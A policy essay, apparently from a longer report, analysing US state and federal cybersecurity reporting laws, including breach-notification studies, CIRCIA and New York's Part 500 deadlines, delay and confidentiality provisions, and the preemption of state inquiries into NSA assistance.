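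These laws differ, but a company can usually obey all of them. It can meet the shortest deadline everywhere. Maryland and New Jersey require companies to notify the attorney general before consumers, which a company can do without breaking another state's law. If two states require different wording, it can send different letters, since each law protects different people. Hayes warns of "potential for conflict", but the main examples are different thresholds for notice. A company may have to notify customers in one state but not in another, which is awkward but possible.

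However, following the strictest rule everywhere means sending more letters about breaches that pose little danger, and people may stop reading them. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices.

States have also reduced the overlap with federal law. Forty-two of the 51 laws exempt financial institutions that comply with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial-privacy law, and 33 do the same for organizations that comply with HIPAA. Under these equivalence clauses, compliance with the federal rule counts as compliance with the state's. Part 500 has no such equivalence, so companies that comply with federal rules must still comply with it separately.

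Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complains that federal bank regulators do not publish the breach notices they receive, so under these clauses the public may never learn of a breach that a state would have disclosed. Only 21 states, however, have searchable public databases of breach notices. Some clauses are also badly written. Arkansas says both that its law does "not apply" to companies under stricter rules and that following those rules counts as complying with it, so a company can't tell whether it is exempt or merely has another way to comply.

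The cost of this variation is unclear. Hayes thinks it may contribute to the high cost of responding to breaches in the United States, but gives no estimate. The SecurityWeek columnist wrote that the complexity was not "a problem worth solving", because specialist lawyers and software could handle it. The columnist was in the business and so had an interest in that view, but the existence of such services does suggest that companies can cope.

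Under a single federal law, a company would still have to investigate the breach, write letters and answer calls. Differences between state laws add mostly legal work: finding out where the victims live, checking each state's rules, and preparing different notices. For a large bank, this is presumably a small part of the total cost. It could matter more to a small online shop with customers in forty states and no lawyer on staff.

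### Do the laws reduce identity theft?

Breach-notification laws raise the number of reported breaches, so researchers have mostly studied their effect on identity theft instead. The laws should reduce identity theft because people who get a notice can protect themselves, and companies that fear having to send one may take better care of data.

Romanosky and colleagues used identity-theft complaints to the FTC from all fifty states between 2002 and 2009, grouped into six-month periods. Because states adopted their laws at different times, they could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. They adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other types of fraud. The published article reports an average fall of 6.1% in identity theft caused by breaches.

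That figure is uncertain, because the estimate varied between versions of the study and with the measure of identity theft. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported at the time that an early version, with data through 2007, found a fall of only about 2%. A later working version found 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When the researchers used the rate of identity theft per person instead of the logarithm of total complaints, they found a fall of about 4%, which was only marginally significant.

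The effect is also puzzlingly large. The FTC complaints in the working version covered identity theft of every kind, including thefts that began with a lost wallet. According to the published article, company breaches cause at most 35% of the identity thefts whose origin is known. If the laws reduced only thefts caused by breaches, a 6% fall in all identity theft would require a fall of at least 17% in those thefts. That is a lot to expect from notification letters, given that fewer than 10% of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach took up free credit monitoring.

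Kesari used about twenty years of FTC data and a different method, comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not. The weights were chosen so that the average matched the adopting state's identity-theft reports as closely as possible before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterward.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
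|---|---|
| Notice when a thief takes encrypted data and the key | −11.5% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed time limit for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The basic result is close to the earlier study's, but notice to a regulator seems to have a larger effect. Companies may fear an investigation more than their customers' annoyance, or officials may be better at reaching people at risk. Kesari's data can't separate these explanations.

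The time-limit result is less reliable because the comparison group matched the adopting states much less well before the change than it did for the other provisions. A state may also have added several provisions in one amendment, so the method could attribute one provision's effect to another. An earlier regression study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, also found that notice to regulators and credit agencies reduced identity theft, as did a right to sue. Its findings on encryption, time limits and low-risk breaches were the opposite of Kesari's.

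Other researchers find no benefit. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) compared states before and after adoption and found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in the misuse of data. Their estimates were precise enough that they regard this as evidence that the laws had no effect. The reporting problem does apply to their breach counts, since fuller reporting could offset a fall in breaches from better security, but it can't fully explain why they found no fall in misuse.

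Bad publicity may also fail to frighten companies into improving their security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari 2024) argues that the way these laws are usually expected to work may be ineffective. Studies of share prices generally find a small drop after a breach announcement and a quick recovery. The retailer TJX put the cost of a breach involving more than 47 million customer records at $178 million, yet its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

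Comparing states with and without these laws could understate the laws' effect. Once a few large states have laws, a national company may improve its security everywhere, which also benefits people in states without a law. Romanosky and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect, although one would be hard to detect.

The laws probably reduced identity theft a little, and telling a regulator probably helped more than telling consumers alone, though the laws may have had no effect on identity theft. The evidence on whether companies suffer fewer break-ins is even weaker, and the best direct study found that they do not.

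### A patchwork or an experiment

Hayes and Hamilton both want a uniform national law. A person's protection depends on where they live, although hackers and most large companies operate nationally. Companies pay lawyers to track differences between state laws that often serve no clear purpose. A Wyoming resident whose Social Security number is stolen needs a warning as much as a Californian does, and no local condition explains why California sets a deadline for that warning and Wyoming doesn't.

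Kesari reads the same history more favorably. States created a protection that Congress would not, extended it to everyone, and kept improving it. A 2011 federal law capping state requirements might have stopped California from setting a 30-day deadline or other states from closing the encryption loophole. Kesari would accept a federal law only if it set a minimum and left states free to go further.

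Kesari is right about what states achieved but gives them too much credit for how they learned. Most states copied California before anyone had results, whereas in a good experiment they would have tried different rules, measured the results and copied the best. Two studies now suggest that notice to a regulator is among the more useful provisions, but 15 of the 51 laws still do not explicitly require it.

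The complaint about cost is reasonable, but the system has still worked. Companies have operated under these laws for two decades, and the equivalence clauses show that states can remove some duplication without waiting for Congress. The case for the laws is weaker on their benefits. If they prevent only a little identity theft, even a modest amount of avoidable legal work is hard to justify, and a single national rule with notice to state regulators might do as much good at lower cost.

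Breach-notification laws are also a less demanding precedent than Part 500 for sharing authority with security agencies. State officials mostly check whether a company sent its notices, which takes little technical skill. The laws leave out much of what intelligence agencies care about. If a foreign spy steals the design of a jet engine but no personal data, no state's law requires a breach notice.

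## When state and federal reporting duties fall on the same company

A defense contractor that loses the design of a jet engine must normally report the loss within 72 hours under its contract with the Defense Department. If its shares trade publicly, it may also have to tell investors through the SEC. Both duties are federal, whereas a lender or an insurer may have to report one attack to several federal agencies, to its state regulator, and to attorneys general in the states where its customers live.

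American law handles this overlap in three ways. Congress can set a federal minimum and let states require more. A government can write an equivalence clause, which lets one report satisfy two duties. If governments do neither, the company must file each report separately.

### Federal minimums in finance and health

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required federal agencies to set standards for how financial institutions protect customer information. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers many non-bank lenders, is one result. The act displaces a state law only where the two are inconsistent, and a state law that gives people greater protection does not count as inconsistent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, decides whether the protection is greater.

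The FTC's rule gives a lender 30 days to report the theft of unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers. Part 500 gives the same lender 72 hours to report an incident to DFS. Both deadlines apply because the federal rule sets a minimum. If it set a maximum, it would probably preempt New York's shorter deadline.

HIPAA instead displaces "contrary" state law, meaning a law that makes it impossible to comply with both or that obstructs HIPAA's purposes. A contrary state law on the privacy of health information still survives if it is more stringent than the federal rule. That exception does not extend to HIPAA's security and breach-notice rules, so a stricter state law on those subjects survives only if it is not contrary. A stricter law usually meets that condition. For example, HIPAA gives a hospital up to 60 days to notify patients of a breach. If a state allows only 30, the hospital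 can comply with both laws by notifying patients on day 20.

A federal minimum works better for security standards than for reporting duties. A company that encrypts its data to the stricter of two standards also meets the looser one, but a report to DFS, however prompt and thorough, does not satisfy a duty to report to the FTC. A federal minimum leaves the state reporting duty in force, so the company has to file twice.

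### CIRCIA's deadlines and its delays

Congress tried to deal with repeated filing in CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting incidents to CISA. A company will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA's April 2024 proposal would apply these duties to more than 300,000 organizations in critical infrastructure sectors. A report would include the function of the affected networks, the intruder's tactics, the suspected culprit and the company's countermeasures, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can sue.

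None of this is in force. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) traces the delays. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the report in July. After missing its October 2025 deadline, CISA planned to finish the rule in May 2026. It then canceled public meetings scheduled for March and April because its funding had lapsed, rescheduled them for June, and moved its target to September.

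The rule went to the White House on October 1. Soon after, the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the White House has often cleared draft rules in a few weeks. Mascellino reported that this one was still pending on November 10.

Companies preparing for CIRCIA therefore have to work from the statute and the 2024 proposal. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check this claim yet.

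### Can a state report count?

The text of CIRCIA on govinfo, the government's online library of laws, excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it must already report "substantially similar information" to "another Federal agency" within a similar time. CISA must also have an agreement with that agency, so a company can't decide for itself that two reports are similar enough. According to a related provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the other agency must pass reports to CISA quickly enough to meet CIRCIA's deadlines, and the government must publish the agreements as far as practicable.

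A report to a state agency such as DFS does not qualify for the exception, which covers only reports to federal agencies. An agreement between DFS and CISA would not help, because the exception does not provide for one.

Conversely, New York could amend Part 500 to let companies meet their state reporting duties by reporting to CISA. govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* includes a provision on government bodies that expressly allow this. DFS would then depend on CISA to forward reports promptly, and would get answers to CISA's questions instead of its own. In return, DFS would have more freedom to use those reports in enforcement.

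Under the same part of the statute, reports to CISA may inform new cybersecurity regulations, consistent with "Federal or State regulatory authority." Congress evidently expected states to keep regulating cybersecurity after CIRCIA, and the act has no clause that displaces their reporting rules. This doesn't settle how far state authority extends, but it counts against the view that involving a federal security agency leaves no room for the states.

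Without an equivalence clause, a company must report to both the state and the federal government. This usually causes no legal conflict, because the company can send two reports, but preparing both may be impractical while an attack is under way.

### One ransomware attack on a lender

Suppose a nonbank mortgage lender is listed on a stock exchange and licensed in New York. It has thousands of customers each in New York, California and Connecticut. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its staff confirm that ransomware has locked important servers and that the attackers copied customers' unencrypted Social Security numbers. The lender pays the ransom at 1 a.m. on Wednesday. That afternoon its executives conclude that the attack is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor.

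The table gives the latest date for each report, assuming that no police request or other exception delays a notice, that the CIRCIA rule keeps the statute's deadlines, and that the lender is large enough for the rule to cover it.

| Latest time | Report | Recipient | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu., March 4, 1 a.m. | Ransom payment notice | DFS | Payment (24 hours) |
| Thu., March 4, 1 a.m. | **New under CIRCIA:** ransom payment report | CISA | Payment (24 hours) |
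| Thu., March 4, 9 a.m. | Incident report | DFS | Determining that the incident occurred (72 hours) |
| Thu., March 4, 9 a.m. | **New under CIRCIA:** incident report | CISA | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred (72 hours) |
| Tue., March 9 | Public filing on Form 8-K | SEC and investors | Deciding that the attack is material (4 business days) |
| Wed., March 31 | Notice of stolen customer data | FTC | Discovery (30 days) |
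| Wed., March 31 | Breach notices | New York customers | Discovery (30 days) |
| With those notices | Notice of the breach | New York attorney general and other state agencies | Notifying New York customers |
| Wed., March 31 | Breach notices | California customers | Discovery (30 days) |
| Fri., April 2 | Explanation of the ransom payment | DFS | Payment (30 days) |
| Thu., April 15 | Copy of the breach notice | California attorney general | Notifying California customers, here on March 31 (15 days) |
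| Fri., April 30 | Breach notices | Connecticut customers | Discovery (60 days) |
| With those notices | Notice of the breach | Connecticut attorney general | Notifying Connecticut customers |

The lender owes 11 reports or sets of notices under current law, nine of them under state law. CIRCIA would add two. The lender could combine these two, because the statute allows a single report when a company pays a ransom within the first 72 hours. The combined report would have to arrive by 1 a.m. on Thursday to meet the deadline for reporting the ransom payment, so the lender would have eight fewer hours to describe the attack.

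CIRCIA's equivalence clause would probably not help this lender. The FTC's 30-day deadline is much longer than CIRCIA's 72 hours. The SEC's clock starts only when the company decides that the attack is material, and a public filing for investors leaves out technical details that CISA wants. Only the two reports to DFS match CIRCIA's deadlines, and they cannot qualify.

Even DFS's rule doesn't match CISA's exactly. The lender reports to DFS after *determining* that an incident occurred, but to CISA after forming a *reasonable belief* that one did. If its staff already had good reason to suspect ransomware at 9 p.m. on Saturday, CISA's deadline would be 9 p.m. on Tuesday, a day and a half before DFS's. The lender's lawyers would have to work out when suspicion became reasonable belief while the engineers were still trying to restore the servers.

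The later deadlines are easier to manage. The lender can write to customers in all three states by March 31 and send the attorneys general their notices at the same time. It still has to prepare different letters and forms, but a month is long enough.

A real company's list could be longer. The lender would probably also hold licenses in California and Connecticut, whose financial regulators may have their own expectations. Its insurer and business partners may have contractual rights to early notice.

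### How many federal rules overlap

In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident-reporting duties in force across 22 agencies. Its report made eight recommendations, including that agencies adopt common definitions, deadlines and triggers.

In a July 2026 report based on a wider search of federal rules, GAO identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, from 37 agencies. Of these, 48 required companies to report incidents, 52 required security plans or other technical information, and 25 required reviews, audits or assessments. Some required more than one of these. Finance had the most incident-reporting rules, with 15 from eight agencies, and transportation had 11.

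The counts of 45 and 48 reporting rules were made using different methods, so they do not show that the number rose. GAO mostly treated each part of the Code of Federal Regulations as one regulation and found regulations by searching for words such as "cybersecurity." It also says that sorting them required judgment and that others might not get exactly the same results.

More importantly, no company faces all 48 requirements. The 15 in finance include separate rules for derivatives exchanges, credit unions and banks, and a credit union doesn't have to follow the rules for derivatives exchanges. GAO therefore calls the requirements "potentially" duplicative. It counted the requirements federal agencies have written, which is easier than measuring how much work a typical company repeats.

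Better evidence of actual conflict comes from a different setting. GAO's *Cybersecurity Efforts Initiated to Harmonize Regulations, but Significant Work Remains* (2024) describes an earlier review of four federal agencies that set security requirements for state governments handling federal data. Depending on the agency, 49% to 79% of the requirements contained specific values that conflicted with another agency's, such as how many failed sign-ins should lock a user out. In that case, the states were struggling with a patchwork of rules that federal agencies had created. The conflicts were also fixable. By March 2026 the agencies had carried out 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and part of the other, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations*, published that month.

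That report also summarizes a September 2025 panel of seven industry representatives. One said companies in their sector already had to report an incident to their regulator within an hour, and that CIRCIA would add another report within 72 hours. Several said such reports took time away from dealing with attacks. Smaller organizations had the most trouble because they often lacked specialist staff.

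GAO held another panel on July 16, 2026, with two representatives each from energy, finance and health care. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultant's account of the results, says that participants from every sector identified federal rules they considered duplicative or conflicting. The finance participants gave the example of a credit union, which has to report to the National Credit Union Administration within 72 hours, would have 24 to 72 hours to report to CISA, and, if the SEC's rules apply, has four business days to file with the SEC. Each rule defines a reportable incident differently.

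The panels provide useful examples but are weak evidence of how common the problem is. GAO chose participants from organizations that had commented on CIRCIA or on the government's plans to align cybersecurity rules, so people with complaints were more likely to be included. In the account of the July panel, "a few" means one or two people.

Electricity companies show why the number of rules can be a misleading measure of the reporting burden. Energy participants named eight federal regulations that they considered duplicative or conflicting, but Ampyx Cyber points out that only two of the 19 regulations that GAO assigns to the energy sector require incident reports. Much of the rest of the burden comes from rules written for other sectors or for companies in general. Companies can also use the Energy Department's form to file the reports that the electric industry's reliability standards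 require, and they filed only 16 reports under those standards in four years. At that rate, filling in forms can hardly be the main burden. Deciding whether an event crosses each reporting threshold probably takes more work, since a company has to do that even when it files nothing.

Federal agencies have been slow to resolve this overlap. GAO found that a forum of regulators set up to coordinate their cybersecurity work had been inactive since late 2024. By May 2026, Homeland Security had not reported what it had done about its own 2023 recommendations. The White House promised in March 2026 to streamline cybersecurity rules but had not published a plan by July.

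### How much of the burden comes from the states

No one has counted state reporting rules the way GAO counted federal ones. Wiley rightly complains in *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* that GAO's total leaves out "proliferating" state duties. Breach-notification laws alone account for 36 duties to notify a state agency, so a comparable count of state rules could easily exceed GAO's 48. A participant in GAO's 2025 panel objected to state and federal rules together, saying "they're all basically saying the same thing."

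The states' share of a company's reporting duties depends heavily on the company. State law accounts for nine of the mortgage lender's 11 duties. A publicly traded national bank would report mostly to federal agencies. It must notify the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious incident, and it would also report to the SEC and, under CIRCIA, to CISA. Part 500 does not apply to it, and most state breach laws exempt institutions that comply with Gramm-Leach-Bliley. An electric utility whose attackers never touched personal data might have very little to report to the states. For the bank and the utility, repealing state law would leave most of the overlapping duties in place.

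The repeal would save the lender more, but it would also remove the state requirement to warn customers whose data was stolen. Neither the FTC nor the SEC would require the lender to write to them. Investors could learn of the attack from a public filing, but a borrower in Hartford could not learn from it that a thief has her Social Security number.

Repeal would also delay the first report to any government. With CIRCIA still unfinished, the lender's earliest federal deadline is the SEC filing on March 9, while Part 500 requires it to notify DFS by March 4. If Congress had displaced state reporting rules when it passed CIRCIA in 2022, then for more than four years no government would have been entitled to a report from this lender within 72 hours. Even someone who would prefer a single federal system in the end therefore has a reason to keep state duties until a federal replacement is working.

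There is no good estimate of how much time or money the state duties add. The panelists found the overall effect of cybersecurity rules hard to estimate, and they were mostly discussing federal rules. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance has made these inefficiencies less important to fix. This is plausible for much of the paperwork, since AI can quickly fill in several forms from one set of facts. AI helps less on the first night of an incident, when the facts are uncertain. Every early report commits the company to a version of events, and a regulator or a customer's lawyer can later compare those versions.

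The lender's clearest duplication would be between DFS and CISA, which would both require a report on the same attack on the same Thursday. Neither government intended this duplication, and CIRCIA does not let CISA accept the report filed with DFS. Once the federal rule takes effect, DFS could remove most of the duplication without waiting for Congress by accepting the report filed with CISA.

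## How reporting laws protect investigations and intelligence

A breach notice can tip off hackers whom the FBI is watching, and fear of a state fine can keep a company from calling the FBI. A report filed with a state agency could also leak, or a journalist could obtain it under a public-records law.

Legislators have dealt with these dangers separately. Delay provisions let a company postpone a notice, use restrictions limit what a government may do with a report, and confidentiality rules keep reports from the public. All of these protections have gaps. Legislators also assumed that a state would be asking about the company's security. When several states instead asked phone companies what they had done for the NSA, none of these protections was enough, and Congress ended the inquiries.

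### Delaying a notice

State breach laws generally let the police postpone a breach notice. California's clause, as FindLaw reproduces it, applies when a law enforcement agency decides that the notice "will impede a criminal investigation." The Code of Virginia's *§ 18.2-186.6. Breach of personal information notification* is broader. It lets a company that has told a law enforcement agency about a breach delay its notice if the agency advises that sending it would impede "a criminal or civil investigation, or homeland or national security." The company must send the notice without unreasonable delay once the agency decides that the notice would no longer do so. Virginia makes the same exception for breaches of medical information.

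The extra words matter when the intruder is a foreign spy, because counterintelligence officers may want to watch the spy for months without planning to prosecute anyone. Virginia's law plainly allows a delay for that purpose, while California's allows one only for a criminal investigation. The FBI can often open such an investigation, since breaking into a computer is a crime whoever does it. But a company with customers in both states has to satisfy both laws, and a single letter to California officials could alert the intruder. The narrowest state exception therefore limits how long a national company can keep a breach secret.

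These clauses can also keep people uninformed for too long. Neither sets a maximum delay or requires a judge to approve the delay. Virginia's clause covers every notice the section requires, including the one to the state attorney general. A federal agent could therefore delay notice to both the attorney general and the victims, who would not know to freeze their credit in the meantime.

The SEC's rule for listed companies sets stricter limits on who can approve a delay and how long it can last. A company may file later than the usual four business days if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure "poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety" and notifies the SEC in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. Any further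 delay requires an SEC order.

| Rule | Who must support the delay | Grounds | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law | A law enforcement agency | Criminal investigation | No set limit |
| Virginia breach law | A law-enforcement agency | Criminal or civil investigation, homeland or national security | No set limit |
| SEC filing | The US Attorney General | Substantial risk to national security or public safety | 120 days without an SEC order |

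Companies seem to use the SEC delay rarely. At least two have disclosed one since the rule took effect in December 2023. AT&T disclosed in July 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers, and that the Justice Department had approved delays in May and June. F5, which makes networking equipment, disclosed in October 2025 that a foreign government's hackers had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department had approved a delay in September. There may be other cases, because the rule does not require companies to mention a delay when they file.

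The F5 case shows why a delay can be both useful and risky. The delay gave the company time to prepare fixes, which it released when it announced the theft. Until then, most of its customers had no way of knowing that a foreign government might already understand the weaknesses in the equipment they were running.

An SEC delay also does not change state deadlines. The mortgage lender hit by ransomware on March 1, 2027, for example, would have to file with the SEC by March 9. The Attorney General could postpone that filing until April 8, but the lender would still have to send letters to its customers in New York and California by March 31. The FBI would have to invoke the state delay provisions separately, and California's might not cover a request based only on national security.

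Part 500 has no comparable delay for the 72-hour report to DFS. A delay is less necessary there because the report goes to a regulator rather than to thousands of customers. Public examples of a state notice spoiling a federal investigation are hard to find, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an agency would seldom disclose that a notice had caused it to lose track of a spy.

### Limits on what regulators may do with a report

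The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators", technical signs of an attack such as the internet address of a hacker's server. Companies that share them with the federal government or with each other are protected from liability, including under antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Indicators that a company gives to the federal government also "shall not be used by any Federal, State, tribal, or local government to regulate" the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. Regulators may still use them when writing new security rules.

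This restriction protects only indicators and defensive measures, so it doesn't cover a company's account to the FBI of how its staff ignored an alarm for six months. The word "lawful" is also open to argument. If leaving a server unpatched violates Part 500, DFS could claim that the restriction doesn't cover that conduct. The company could reply that this reading would remove the protection whenever it was needed.

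CIRCIA's restriction is broader because it applies to the account of the incident itself. No federal, state, local or tribal government may use information about an incident "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" (CISA) to regulate a company. This doesn't apply to a government that accepts a report to CISA as meeting its own reporting requirement.

Suppose a New York lender reports to CISA that intruders entered through a server it had left unpatched for a year, but doesn't report the intrusion to DFS. Even if DFS receives a copy of the CISA report, it can't use that report to fine the lender for the unpatched server or for failing to notify DFS. But if a DFS examiner finds the same server on a routine visit, DFS can act on that finding, because the restriction applies to the report and not to facts DFS learns independently.

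The law is less clear if the examiner visits *because* of the report. DFS would have gathered the evidence with its own powers, so it would not have obtained the information "solely" from CISA. But choosing a company for examination is itself a way of regulating it. Courts have not had to resolve this because mandatory reporting to CISA has not begun.

The restriction should hinder DFS fairly little, since DFS can demand its own reports and inspect companies' records. It could hinder attorneys general more, because they usually have no examiners and may not know that a company's security was poor unless someone tells them. They can demand documents, but they first need a reason to suspect the company.

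CIRCIA treats uncooperative companies differently. If CISA has to subpoena a company, it may pass evidence of violations to the Justice Department or the appropriate federal regulator. The act does not give state regulators the same access. DFS could therefore hear nothing about a company that had ignored first DFS and then CISA. Keeping that information from DFS seems hard to justify as a reward for cooperation.

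### The 2015 law keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 information-sharing law to last ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, and stayed lapsed for about six weeks, until the deal that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it through January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days. An appropriations act extended it to September 30, 2026 (according to the legal blog Byte Back), and a stopgap funding bill moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Eighteen days before that deadline, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that it had not changed.

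The law has broad support. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants to add an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with sharing information about cyber threats. In November 2026, three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the law for another decade (Geller 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They hoped to put the renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

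A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have both extended the 2015 law through fiscal 2035 and preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

The lapses offer a rough test of how much companies depend on these protections. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, the lapses were short, and the law still protects information that companies shared before it expired. Still, sharing might have dropped more sharply if fear of regulators were the main thing holding companies back.

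Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another model on its answers. But the immediate problem for companies that want reliable protection from state regulators is that whenever the federal law lapses, newly shared indicators are no longer protected from DFS, even though New York hasn't changed its own rules.

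### Keeping reports out of public records

Public-records laws let anyone request government documents, so a report to a regulator could end up with a journalist, a competitor or the hackers responsible for the attack. Under Part 500, information that companies submit is covered by the exemptions from disclosure in New York's banking, insurance, financial services and public-records laws. CIRCIA exempts reports to CISA from the federal Freedom of Information Act and state disclosure laws.

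An older federal law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, protects information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of infrastructure such as power plants and pipelines. If the department passes protected information to a state, the state may not release it under its own public-records law and may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate and prosecute crimes. The state may still obtain the same facts independently and use them as its own law allows.

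That freedom also limits secrecy, because federal protection doesn't cover every copy of the information. Santa Clara County, California, refused to release a digital map of its land parcels, partly because the Department of Homeland Security had accepted the map as protected infrastructure information. In *County of Santa Clara v. California First Amendment Coalition* (2009), a state appeals court rejected this defense, holding that the federal restriction applied to governments that received such information from the department, not to the county that had submitted it.

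By similar reasoning, a report that a bank sends to DFS would probably not gain federal protection just because the bank also sent it to CISA. The exemptions in New York's records law would determine whether DFS had to release it. Those exemptions may well be adequate, but a company that reports to several states depends on each state's records law and filing practices.

Breach notices also can't be kept confidential, because their purpose is to tell people about a breach. A company can leave investigative details out of the letters, but it has to delay sending them to keep the hackers from learning that it has discovered the breach.

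### When states asked about the NSA

In May 2006, amid press reports that phone companies had given the NSA their customers' calling records, 22 Verizon customers in Maine asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to investigate. Verizon would neither confirm nor deny that it had helped the agency, but it pointed the commission to its press releases, which denied giving the NSA customers' call records.

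On August 9 the commission ordered a Verizon officer to swear that seven statements from the press releases were true and not misleading. Maine argued that statements Verizon had already published could not be state secrets. On August 21, the day the sworn answer was due, the United States sued to block it.

Officials in four other states went further:

- Missouri's utility commissioners issued subpoenas asking AT&T how many Missouri customers' records it had given the NSA.
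- New Jersey's attorney general used the state's consumer-protection law to demand documents from ten carriers, including any federal orders to hand over call records.
- Connecticut's utility regulator opened a case after a complaint from the American Civil Liberties Union, which sent AT&T about thirty questions. Some concerned the NSA, but others asked only about published privacy policies.
- Vermont's public service department asked AT&T and Verizon what they had given the NSA, when, and whether they were still doing it.

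The United States sued in each state, arguing that the inquiries intruded on federal powers over national security and foreign affairs, and that the answers were state secrets. In the Maine case, it said that even a truthful "no" could do damage, because an enemy would learn which phone companies were safe to use. Maine's narrow question does create a real difficulty, because if companies that had not helped could swear to it, people would draw conclusions about any company that refused.

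Maine's commission persisted, and in January 2007 it summoned Verizon to a contempt hearing and warned of fines and imprisonment. In *United States v. Adams*, Woodcock, the federal judge in Maine, stopped the hearing the day before it was due. He wrote that the commission was "acting beyond its depth" on the national-security effects of its order.

That phrase supports the view that states lack the expertise for security matters, but Woodcock did not doubt that the commissioners could understand the issues. He was concerned that nothing suggested the commission had ever had a procedure for reviewing classified information, and that no later ruling could undo the damage once a secret came out. Verizon described itself as "caught between two conflicting sovereigns", and punishing it for obeying the federal government would have been unfair. The order was also temporary, and Woodcock accepted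 that the federal government might turn out to be using national security to hide an improper relationship with Verizon.

All five disputes then moved to a federal court in California, where the states did better. Walker (2007), in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, rejected the argument that federal law preempted the inquiries. The court found that no statute expressly barred them and that Congress had not taken over the whole field, since it had left room for states to regulate utilities and protect customers' privacy, and the federal surveillance law allowed for some litigation in state courts. The states' orders also placed duties on phone companies, not on the NSA, under laws that applied to unauthorized disclosures in general.

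The federal government also relied on statutes that protect the NSA's secrets. Walker saw no inevitable conflict, because the government could intervene in a state proceeding and object to particular questions. He also found that presidential orders on classified information did not displace state law by themselves, and that any effect on foreign affairs was incidental. But he left open whether the states could demand answers that involved state secrets, while an appeals court considered a related case.

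Congress acted before the courts had finished. Officials from the five states had jointly objected in October 2007 to any law that would stop their inquiries, and in January 2008 Maine's attorney general, Steve Rowe, urged Maine's U.S. senators to vote against one, according to *AG Rowe Urges Maine's Senators to Reject FISA Amendment* (Maine Attorney General's Office, 2008). Their objections failed, and the FISA Amendments Act, which revised the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, became law on July 10, 2008.

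Under Section 803 of that act, now in the U.S. Code as *§ 1885b. Preemption*, "No State shall have authority to" investigate a communications provider's "alleged assistance to an element of the intelligence community." A state also may not require anyone to disclose information about that assistance, go to court to force disclosure, or penalize the provider for assisting. The section applied to inquiries already under way, and the United States can sue to enforce it.

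The states argued that section 803 violated their sovereignty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009) and stopped all five inquiries. The court reasoned that the Constitution stops Congress from ordering state officials to carry out a federal program, but section 803 only barred them from investigating. Because intelligence work is mainly a federal responsibility, the court found displacing state law there "especially uncontroversial from the standpoint of federalism."

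The same judge ruled for the states in 2007 and against them in 2009, and the main change was the new statute. The case is good evidence that Congress can bar states from acting on this subject, but weaker evidence that national security bars them even without a statute. Woodcock's order, however, shows that another judge was prepared to stop a state before Congress had acted.

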